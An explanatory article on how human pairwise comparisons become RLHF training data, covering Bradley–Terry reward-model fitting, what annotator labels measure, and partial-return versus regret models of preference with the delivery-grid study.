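# What a Human Comparison of Two AI Outputs Measures

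## How a comparison becomes training data, and three readings of it

Developers often want an AI system to do things that nobody knows how to specify with a formula, such as give a helpful answer or make a simulated robot do a convincing backflip. The usual workaround is pairwise comparison, in which a person looks at two outputs for the same prompt or task and marks one as better or calls them equal. This person, called an annotator, is usually paid and usually works from written instructions. The stored result is called a label. Developers collect thousands of labels and fit a reward model to them, which gives any output a numerical score. They then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

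Comparing two outputs is easier than scoring each out of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can easily pick the more accurate or more concise of two. However, the label records only which output won. The annotator may have chosen it because they liked it, because it looked right in the time available, or because it met a rule in someone else's handbook. The stored label is the same in each case, but the reason matters because training pushes the system toward whatever made the difference.

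### One comparison from start to finish

Companies publish little about how they collect comparisons. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current edition September 2026), Lambert (2025) counts this among the most opaque parts of the pipeline and reports that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Much of what is publicly known therefore still comes from two 2022 papers, one by a team at OpenAI and one by a team at Anthropic.

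A comparison starts with a prompt. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about four fifths of the reward model's prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on an OpenAI web page, and annotators wrote the rest (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The annotators, about 40 contractors, had to guess what the customers had wanted, and they skipped a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong. At Anthropic, crowdworkers held a conversation with the model, so whoever judged an answer had also asked the question (Bai and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). That removes the guessing, but Lambert lists it as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the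 answers, since people may reward an answer that flatters them.

The outputs usually come from the model in training or a closely related model. In Anthropic's interface, crowdworkers saw two responses at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. In a separate exercise, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Lambert describes the answer scale as having eight steps, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie.

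OpenAI's annotators first rated each output separately from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice or failure to follow the instruction. They then ranked between four and nine outputs, and were encouraged to use ties where two seemed about equally good. Software split each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. All the pairs from a ranking come from one person at one sitting. When the team shuffled them into the dataset like independent observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they kept each ranking's pairs together during training.

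Much of what annotators express at this stage never reaches the reward model. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison at the weakest strength and ignored strength in the rest, so a clear preference counts the same as an overwhelming one. An earlier experiment kept slightly more of this information. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of behaviour by a simulated robot or a player of Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or say that the two could not be compared. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left the "cannot compare" answers out of the database.

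Each comparison is stored as a short record. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $(x, y_1, y_2, Z)$: the prompt, the two responses, and a label that is 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did. The record doesn't include the annotator's reason or what the annotator checked. This omission has practical consequences. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Bai and colleagues report that the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking the links.

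### Fitting the reward model

A reward model for text is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Write $r_A$ for the score of output A and $r_B$ for the score of output B, both for the same prompt. To get from scores to choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the rating system for chess players:

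$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the annotator chooses A. In the older form of the model, which Lambert gives first, each item has a positive strength, and its probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The scores are the logarithms of those strengths.

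Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The difference is 2, and $e^2$ is about 7.39, so the model puts the odds at roughly 7.4 to 1 on A, a probability of 0.88. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices people in fact made come out as probable as possible. The usual measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

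$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is $-\ln 0.881 = 0.13$ if the annotator chose A, as predicted, and $-\ln 0.119 = 2.13$ if the annotator chose B. Training corrects the score gap in proportion to the derivative of the loss, whose size is the predicted probability of the response the annotator rejected. That is 0.12 after a choice of A and 0.88 after a choice of B, so one surprising label moves the gap about as much as seven expected ones.

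If 88 annotators in 100 choose A, the average loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores equals $\ln(88/12)$, which is very nearly 2. Ouyang and colleagues describe this gap as the log odds that a person will prefer one response to the other. A developer can work out from the gap how often people choose A, but not how much better A is, because very different groups of annotators can produce the same 88%. Everyone might slightly prefer A but sometimes choose B, or 88 people might firmly prefer A and 12 firmly prefer B. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who reads some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If all careful readers would choose A and 24% of the labels are coin flips, half the flips go to B and A again gets 88% of the labels.

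The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change any probability, so a high score by itself does not mean the answer is good. Lambert similarly points out that the chosen answer in a pair may well be wrong, as long as the other was worse.

When an annotator declared a tie, Christiano and colleagues counted half a vote for each clip, which makes the loss smallest when the two clips have equal scores. They also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. People make mistakes even on obvious pairs, and under the plain formula such a mistake produces a very large loss. With this assumption, the predicted probability can never exceed 0.95, and a score gap of 2 predicts 0.84 instead of the plain formula's 0.88. To score a whole clip, they added up the predicted rewards of its individual moments. This assumes that people judge behaviour by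 its total reward. Later researchers have disputed that assumption, arguing that annotators may attend to regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones.

The formula matches real choices very well on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs by score gap and compared predicted with observed accuracy. The two matched closely for a model fitted to helpfulness labels alone, and the model was slightly under-confident when they mixed in harmlessness labels. The match held on outputs like those in the training data, but they report significant failures when RLHF pushed scores much higher. So there is good evidence that a reward model can predict what a group of crowdworkers will choose. This doesn't show which qualities the crowdworkers were choosing for, since a reward model can be perfectly calibrated even to people who reward broken links.

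### What the fit assumes

A developer who reads the scores as a measure of what people value needs three assumptions beyond the arithmetic: that the annotator has a value for each output, that the comparison task elicits it, and that any remaining variation is noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list very similar assumptions as the field's implicit measurement model in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contains real preferences. Technical papers mostly assume this model without arguing for it. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *AlpacaFarm*, which presents a simulator for testing RLHF methods, that each label comes from an unobserved human reward function. Liu and colleagues describe the standard label as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population, and say that people who train reward models have largely adopted this assumption unconsciously.

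*From Approximation to Emergence* offers a more modest interpretation. It treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation, in which the score stands for whatever aspects of the response the annotator was using on the sampled outputs. The statistics are then sound whatever the labels mean, and using the formula doesn't require believing that human values are literally single numbers. This seems right, and it protects the method from many philosophical objections. But it also gives up the claim developers most want to make, since the annotator might have been judging by the length of the answer.

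Ghafouri and colleagues say the stronger assumptions hold reasonably well when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, have views that persist over time, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially where one response is clearly better. They worry about value-laden or ambiguous cases, such as whether a reply on a political topic is neutral. The assumptions are weakest in these cases, which developers care a great deal about.

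### Where people still do the comparing

In some parts of training, human comparison is no longer the default source of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, and the developer can train on the result instead of a human comparison. Automatic checks also work for instructions with a testable constraint, such as starting every sentence with the letter g. Lambert reports that since late 2024 developers have extended this approach with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. A language model applies the criteria to each output. Rubrics have brought gains in areas such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

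Language models also produce preference labels directly. As of 2026, Lambert estimates that a human label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

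Developers still use human labelers mainly to judge style, tone and other qualities that are hard to define in a checklist, and to label difficult items while AI judges label most of the data. NVIDIA has trained recent models on a mixture of human and AI labels. Companies also gather comparisons from their own users by showing two answers in a chat window and asking which is better. Lambert says the industry often sees human data as a substantial competitive advantage, but the proportion of human to AI labels used to train the latest models is not public.

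His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This is probably useful for planning a budget. But bias is measured relative to a target, and the rule doesn't include one. A label could have low bias as a record of what annotators like but high bias as a record of which answer is correct.

### Three readings of a label

An **own preference** is what the annotator wants or likes by their own standard. An **impression** is the annotator's belief about an output's quality, based on what they saw and had time to check. A **guideline judgement** is the verdict the annotator reaches by applying a standard someone else wrote.

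The three readings answer two different questions, so they are not mutually exclusive categories for labels. Own preference and guideline judgement describe whose standard the annotator applied, while impression describes what evidence the annotator had when applying it. Whether annotators follow a company's guidelines or their own taste, they have only an impression of whether an answer is accurate, which they may form in ten seconds or after half an hour with a reference book. Someone who prizes accuracy above all can still prefer a false answer if they don't know it is false.

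Which standard annotators should apply depends partly on what developers want them for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles. Under the extension model, annotators extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. A developer who wants this needs guideline judgements and will treat personal taste as contamination. Under the evidence model, annotators supply evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks, so what matters is what they know or how well they represent the community. Under the authority model, annotators have some authority to decide as representatives of the public, and their answers carry weight because of who they are. The developer then needs their independent view, which coaching by the designers would spoil.

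The wording of a question can point annotators toward one role. Coyne's examples include asking which output best fits company policy (extension), whether an output is true given what the annotator knows (evidence), and whether the system should be able to produce it (authority). Many real questions don't indicate a role. An annotator told to ensure that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to go by company policy, their own sense of those words or their community's standards, and Coyne expects the resulting data to be a jumble of all three.

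The two 2022 projects differ on this. Coyne points out that OpenAI's researchers described themselves as aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, with annotators working from instructions the researchers wrote. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. A 1 in OpenAI's data therefore records something rather different from a 1 in Anthropic's data, though both projects used essentially the same loss function.

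A third question is whether the annotator has a stable attitude to report, as the discussion so far has assumed. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is not always so. Sometimes people answer because the task demands it, even when the content gives them no basis for a preference, as with two routine greetings. In other cases they form a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, and the result carries some information but may not hold in a different context. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish both cases from artefacts of the measuring process and from genuine preferences, but allow that the boundaries blur.

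### A wrong dose and a missing note

Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. Output A is four paragraphs long and includes a safety note that the developer's guidelines require, but it gives the wrong dose. Output B gives the correct dose in one line, without the note.

An annotator who likes short answers and chooses by taste picks B. If the developer asks the same annotator to apply the guidelines but allows no time to look anything up, the annotator picks A, because both doses seem plausible and only A has the note. If the annotator can check the dose, the choice under the same guidelines is B, because they rank accuracy above everything else.

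| | Dose unchecked | Dose checked |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator goes by a taste for brevity | B | B |
| Annotator applies the guidelines | A | B |

Output B wins in three of the four cells, for two unrelated reasons. If a reward model scores A 2 points above B, each of those B labels produces the same loss of 2.13 and the same gradient on the scores. What the model learns beyond this pair depends on the rest of the data. If most of the other labels also come from people who prefer short answers, scores will rise for short answers in general, including those with the wrong dose. The two reasons would lead to different labels on a second pair, in which the short answer is wrong and the long one is correct. Labellers who prefer short answers would choose the wrong dose, while those who follow the guidelines and check the answers would choose the right one.

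The annotator who gave the label for A applied the guidelines correctly to what they knew. They needed to know the correct dose and have enough time to use that information. A developer who sees an expert overturn the label might conclude that the instructions were unclear and rewrite them, but that wouldn't fix the problem here.

### Four tests

No amount of staring at a single label will separate these explanations. A second label, under changed conditions, sometimes can.

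One test is to **change the annotator** while keeping the pair, the instructions and the available information fixed. If labels record annotators' own preferences, they should vary with taste. A reader who likes thorough answers and hasn't checked the dose may choose A, where the reader who prefers brevity chose B. Guideline judgements should vary less, at least where the guideline settles which output is better. The test is confounded, though, because two people with the same tastes may disagree if they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

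One test is to **add information**, for example by giving the annotator a reliable source for the dose. An impression should change if the new fact bears on the standard in use. In the table above, the guideline row changes but the brevity row doesn't. A label that stays the same is therefore ambiguous, since the annotator may have already known the fact or may not care about it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) offers some experimental support for the general idea. It reports a human study in which a single video about an agent's behaviour, shown before the comparisons, shifted people's preferences significantly. It also warns that information can steer annotators. Its criterion is whether the demonstrations are representative of what the agent really does. A similar rule would make sense for text, because a developer who supplies facts only when they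 favour one output is no longer running a test.

Another test is to change the standard in the instructions while keeping the annotator and the information the same. If the annotator still hasn't checked the dose, dropping the requirement for a safety note removes the main reason to choose A. An annotator who was applying the guidelines may well switch to B, while one who was following their own taste should not. However, small changes in the wording of a question can also shift people's answers, as Coyne notes from research on surveys. A sensible control is to give some annotators a paraphrase of the instructions that keeps the old standard. If their labels change as much as everyone else's, the shift came from the wording rather than the new standard.

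One test is to ask the same person about the same pair again after a delay, with the outputs in the opposite order, or with the question in equivalent words. If the label reflects an attitude, the answer should mostly stay the same. This test is worth running first, because if an annotator's answers change when nothing relevant has changed, a change after new information or new instructions means very little.

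All four tests need data that an ordinary file of comparisons may not contain. Ghafouri and colleagues list items repeated across sessions, equivalent questions in different words, randomised order and records that identify the annotator. A developer who has only one anonymous label per pair cannot run any of the tests later.

Repetition is also the easiest test to over-interpret. Liu and colleagues propose monitoring annotators by their consistency with themselves, partly because preference data has no answer key to check against. That should catch an annotator who chooses at random. It will not catch one who always picks B because it is short, or one who always picks A without ever looking up the dose.

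## Whether annotators judge outcomes or decisions

An annotator comparing two answers to a question can read both to the end, but one comparing two clips of a robot or a video game usually sees only a second or two from the middle of a longer task. They might tally what went well or badly on screen, or they might consider how sensibly the robot acted, given where it started and where it could go next. These two ways of judging produce different labels in many ordinary cases, and a developer who assumes the wrong one can end up training a system to avoid its goal.

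Most later work has followed Christiano and colleagues in assuming that people add up the rewards within a clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) made the main case for the rival view, that people respond to regret.

### Two ways to score a segment

For a van driving on a grid of streets, the **state** is the cell the van is in, and the **actions** are moves to neighbouring cells. Each step has a **reward**, a number that is higher the more the annotator likes what happened in that step. The **reward function**, the rule that assigns these numbers, represents what the annotator wants, and the developer hopes to infer it from the labels. A **segment** is a short run of states and actions, such as three moves by the van.

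The **optimal value** of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the expected total reward from that point until the task ends if the van always takes the best action. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the task ends at the destination. A cell five steps from the destination then has an optimal value of −5.

The partial return $G$ of a segment is the sum of the rewards inside it. The partial-return model puts this sum where the score stood in the Bradley–Terry formula:

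$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(G_A - G_B), \qquad G_A = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

The regret model also counts where the segment began and where it ended. When every action has a certain result, the regret of a segment that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0) - \big(G_A + V^*(s_T)\big)$$

The bracket holds what the van has earned so far plus the most it can still earn. Regret is the shortfall from the best total that was available at the start. A van that makes no mistakes has a regret of 0. Because people are supposed to favour low regret, the order of subtraction flips:

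$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

In Knox and colleagues' opening example, each step costs 1 and both segments last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. If both start five steps from the goal, segment A, which moves towards the goal twice, ends three steps away, and its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. Segment B, which moves away twice, ends seven steps away, and its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The partial-return model predicts that each segment will get half the labels. The regret model gives A a probability of $\sigma(4)$, or about 98%. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will choose A, as most people probably would.

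Many tasks have the same form as this example. In chess, go and football, reward comes only with a goal or at the end of the game, so two clips from the middle of a chess game both have a partial return of 0. The partial-return model therefore predicts that an annotator is equally likely to prefer a brilliant sequence of moves or a string of blunders.

Partial return can also favour the clip with the worse driving. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a car about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −5 for a scrape and −100 for a crash. The first clip ends before any penalty, so its partial return is 0, against −5 for the second, and the partial-return model predicts that most people will choose the first. But the best result still possible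 for the first car fell from 0 to −100 during the clip, a regret of 100. For the second car, a scrape was already the best result possible when the clip began, so its regret is 0.

The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The starting values cancel and the final values are 0, so only the partial returns remain. Comparing whole attempts at a task is therefore one way to avoid the dispute. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this in its experiments, citing the 2022 finding that partial-return labels on segments do not match human judgements. However, a label on a long attempt gives little information about which moment accounts for it.

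### When a bad decision turns out well

Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one in ten million chance of paying $1 million. The expected winnings are ten cents, so buying a ticket loses $1.90 on average. One clip shows somebody buying a ticket and winning, and the other shows somebody keeping their $2. An annotator who judges outcomes picks the first clip, while one who judges decisions picks the second.

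The regret formula above would side with the winner, because it uses what happened to happen. To forgive bad luck and ignore good luck, Knox and colleagues replace the actual result of each action with its expected result. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The general definition of regret is

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

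Each term is the expected reward lost through one decision. Buying the ticket has a regret of 1.90 whether or not it wins, and not buying has a regret of 0. With rewards in dollars, the model predicts that 87% of labels will favor the person who kept the money.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat the simpler formula as a separate account of how people choose. With its sign reversed, it becomes the **change in expected return**:

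$$\Delta(A) = G_A + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

An annotator who follows this model cares about what the van gained and how much better its position is at the end than at the start. If nothing happens by chance, this is the same as judging by regret. In the lottery the two differ, because the winner's expected return went up by almost a million dollars.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. Neither is irrational, but the resulting labels carry different information. A preference for the lottery winner indicates that a million dollars is good, while a preference for the person who kept the $2 indicates that the ticket was a poor buy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately collect both kinds of label, since together they provide more information than either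 does alone.

### What unlimited labels would settle

Even if people followed one of these models exactly, and a developer could collect unlimited labels on every possible pair of segments of a given length, the labels might not determine how the system should behave. Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. Knox and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if both make the same behaviour optimal, and call a preference model identifiable if its labels always lead to a reward function equivalent to the true one.

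The regret model passes this test. The reward function that best fits unlimited labels must reproduce the choice probability for every pair, and therefore the whole ranking of segments by regret. Regret is never negative, and it is 0 only when every action in the segment is optimal. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore the optimal ones, and together they contain every optimal action. Any other reward function that fits the labels puts the same segments at the top, so the same actions are optimal under it. The proof holds whether or not the labels are noisy.

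Partial return has no such reference point. The segment with the highest sum may have benefited from luck or a good starting position. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between playing safe, which earns 0, and taking a risk, which leads to a win or a loss of 10 with equal probability. If a win is worth 11, the risk is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If a win is worth 9, the risk is worth −0.5 on average and playing safe is better. The scores under each model are as follows:

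| Value of a win | Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Take the risk and win | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 11 | Play safe | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | Take the risk and lose | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |
| 9 | Take the risk and win | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 9 | Play safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Take the risk and lose | −10 | −10 | 0.5 |

An annotator who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether a win is worth 11 or 9. The best action differs between the two cases but the labels do not, so a developer could not learn from any number of them whether to take the risk. The same is true if the annotator judges by change in expected return. But an annotator who judges by regret prefers both risky segments to the safe one when a win is worth 11, and the safe one to both risky segments when it is worth 9.

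Noise can in principle make the partial-return model work, because the frequency of surprising labels depends on the size of the gap. Under the logistic formula, an annotator would choose playing safe over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Using this would require an enormous dataset and annotators whose mistakes followed the formula exactly. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise an "undesirable crutch".

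They also simulated the problem on small grids with risky cells and trained each learner on 3,000 labels generated by the model it assumed. The regret learner found near-optimal behaviour on every grid. The partial-return learner did equally well when a win was worth 1 and a loss −50. When a win was worth 1,000 and a loss −50, it failed on all ten grids, even with noisy labels.

Another failure can occur even without chance events. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, which is harmless if a developer only wants to rank finished answers but matters when rewards build up over time and the task can end early. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the van reaches its destination. Adding 2 to the reward for every step adds 6 to the partial return of any three-step segment. The differences between segments stay the same, so labels that follow partial return are the same under both reward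 functions, with or without noise. But each step now has a reward of +1, so the best plan is to drive around forever without arriving. Under the regret model, the predicted labels change because the new reward changes which moves are mistakes.

Many developers avoid this problem by making every attempt last the same number of steps, as Christiano and colleagues did. Knox and colleagues instead set the reward after the end of a task to 0 and include segments in which the van arrives early. This sets the zero point of the reward scale, but it assumes that annotators see no value in the time after arrival. An annotator who thinks the van could start another delivery may see some.

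Partial return also loses information when segments last a single step. The sum then contains only one reward, so we cannot infer from the labels how heavily the annotator discounts later rewards, and the best behaviour can depend on that discount. The best-known language-model projects treated each response as a single step.

### The delivery-grid study

To test whether people follow a given model when they label, Knox and colleagues needed to know those people's reward function, so they taught them one. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and explained a delivery game played on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the delivery. Each step cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins added $1 and roadblocks took away $1. The workers practised driving the van and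 then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Of 143 people, they removed 58 for their results on a comprehension quiz and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 labels.

They then tested how well each model predicted labels it had not been fitted to, using the true rewards and adjusting only their overall scale. The average loss was 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses mean that the models typically gave the recorded answer a probability of roughly 50%, 54% and 56%. Regret did clearly better than partial return, but neither predicted individual labels very well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because no model of this form can have a loss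 below 0.69 on a "same" answer. Allowing for a fixed rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, improved neither model.

The size of the gap may not generalize to other datasets, because Knox and colleagues deliberately picked many pairs on which the two models predict different winners. This makes the test more sensitive, but a random sample of clips could show a larger or smaller gap.

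A check that doesn't depend on the exact formula for regret is more persuasive. The researchers grouped pairs with the same difference in partial return and tested whether the change in the van's prospects, from the start of a segment to its end, still predicted the choice. It did, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 in both groups that were large and varied enough to test. Whatever rule the annotators used, they were considering more than the rewards on screen.

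Next, the researchers hid the true rewards and tried to recover them from the labels. They split the data into training sets of different sizes, fitted a reward function to each under both models, and computed the best behaviour under each fitted function. They scored that behaviour from 0 for a van moving at random to 1 for perfect driving, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 18 to 90 labels per training set, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always reached it, though the regret model's average score was slightly higher in nearly every case. When the learned rewards were tested on 100 new maps, the models performed about equally at some training set sizes, but the partial-return model failed roughly twice as often at about 90 and about 360 labels.

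The choice of model can matter even when there is a lot of data. The partial-return model did well only because the researchers had collected more labels to help it. On the 1,437 labels from the first round, it scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999. In that round, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so the labels could not show whether an extra move was good or bad. The later labels included segments that ended early, and when the researchers removed only those segments, the score dropped back to −12.7. The ambiguity about adding a constant to every step's reward is therefore a practical problem that occurred with real annotators and well over a thousand labels.

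### What the grid leaves open

The study gives good evidence against the idea that people only add up the rewards they see. Its evidence that people judge decisions is weaker, because every action on the delivery grid had only one possible result. In that case, the change in expected return is regret with its sign reversed, so the two models predict the same choices. A person who asks "was that a good move?" and a person who asks "is the van better off now?" would give identical labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2022 study, make this point about it and propose treating the two models separately.

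The labels also fit regret less exactly than the headline comparison suggests. Knox and colleagues fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the starting value, the partial return and the final value. Regret corresponds to weights of −1, 1 and 1, and partial return alone to 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest was 1, were −0.53, 1.0 and 0.94, and the loss fell to 0.55. People gave where the van ended up nearly as much weight as regret does, but gave where it started only about half as much.

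This matters when two segments start in different places. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. Van A starts nine steps from the destination and drives three steps straight towards it, so it ends six steps away with a regret of 0. Van B starts three steps away, takes one step in the wrong direction and then two towards the destination, so it ends only two steps away but has a regret of 2. Regret predicts that 88% of labels will go to A, while the fitted weights predict that about 55% will go to B. So the average annotator in this study seems to have given the van some credit for starting close to its destination. Annotators may have cared about the final position for its own sake, or they may not have looked carefully at the starting point, but we can't tell which from the weights.

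The training may also have influenced people's judgments. The researchers told them that the goal was to maximise the van's financial outcome and had them complete deliveries themselves before judging any. Someone who has just driven to the destination several times is likely to notice whether a van is heading there. An annotator who sees clips of an unfamiliar robot, with no stated goal, has less reason to think about what comes next and is less able to work it out.

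The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues designed the grid so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move was often hard to find, and regret still predicted labels better than partial return did. This is mildly reassuring, but we can't infer much from it about tasks where the annotator is less skilled than the system and may mistake an excellent but unfamiliar move for a blunder.

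Regret also takes more computation than partial return, because the learner needs the optimal value of each state, and these values change whenever its estimate of the rewards changes. Knox and colleagues approximated them by solving the delivery task in advance for 70 made-up reward functions. They are optimistic about scaling this up, but the delivery task had only six reward features. Partial return remains popular in large part because it is simpler.

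Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide most of the newer human evidence. They tested whether training or a change of question can make people follow a chosen model, but their untrained groups are informative here. In one experiment, people judged segments from a different grid, with a spaceship in place of the van and different rewards. Regret fitted the untrained group's labels better than partial return fitted the labels of people trained to use it. This suggests that the 2022 result was not peculiar to one map. However, each group had only ten people, and the researchers again taught everyone the rewards.

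They also ran an experiment that used chance to separate decisions from outcomes, adding tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random, at no cost. Entering a tunnel is sensible when the destination is far away and foolish when it is close, but a foolish entry can still turn out well. A question meant to draw attention to outcomes made the labels fit regret significantly better. With ten people per group and an effect in a direction the researchers had not expected, this is weak evidence about which model people follow without prompting.

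### Annotators who are wrong about what happens next

Regret and change in expected return both use the true optimal value, as if annotators knew how the task would continue under perfect play. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace it with the annotator's own estimate $V$, which may be wrong. They call the result the **bootstrapped return**:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big([G_A + V(s_T^A)] - [G_B + V(s_T^B)]\big)$$

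This model leaves out the starting value, so it gives full credit to a van that began close to its destination. The fitted weights from the delivery study lie about halfway between this model and the regret model.

Marklund and Van Roy use the example of a robot looking for treasure to show how an annotator's beliefs affect their choice. Each step carries a small penalty. In one clip the robot takes a single step to the left, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. Most people would choose the clip with two steps. But an annotator with the same goal who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would choose the step to the left as a shortcut.

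Suppose the annotator is wrong and the grid does not wrap around. A learner that has the true map and assumes regret treats the annotator as having perfect knowledge, so it infers from their approval of a step into a dead end that there is something valuable at the left edge. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to a mistaken estimate of $V$ and leave its estimate of the rewards unchanged. Similarly, a chess annotator may often choose clips in which a player captures the queen. A developer would want the system to learn that the annotator likes winning and believes that taking the queen helps.

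The learner can separate the rewards from the value estimate $V$ because rewards count at every step, while $V$ counts only at the end. If two segments end in the same state, $V$ cancels and the label depends only on the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works in general under two assumptions. First, some reward function captures what the annotator wants over the long run. Second, the annotator prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it, and the starting point of that imagined future has no permanent effect. Under these assumptions, if rewards and value estimates together reproduce the annotator's choices, the rewards match the annotator's goals, no matter how wrong the annotator is about the future.

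Their experiment used two simulated annotators on a five-by-five grid. One simulated a person who knew the map, and the other a person who believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the far side. The learner recovered the same rewards from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of the rewards. That is about eight times the number of labels in the delivery study, for a much smaller grid, partly because the learner had to estimate rewards and values separately for every cell. Learning was slower when the annotator's value estimates were larger, and faster when both segments ended in the same place.

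Other researchers have adopted similar models. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the bootstrapped return but replaces the annotator's estimate with the optimal value, which again assumes that the annotator's beliefs are correct. *SP3O* (2026), a method that trains a system from comparisons of segments without a separate reward model, uses a preference model intermediate between partial return and regret. It accounts for what may follow a segment but drops some of the assumptions behind regret. Both rely on the argument that the end of a clip matters to people, but neither formula establishes how people weigh it.

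Nobody knows which model a given annotator follows, so the developer may guess wrong. Marklund and Van Roy work out whether each learner would recover the right goals from unlimited labels, assuming the learner knows the true map. They consider tasks that never end, so the problem of adding a constant does not arise.

| How the annotator chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
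|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

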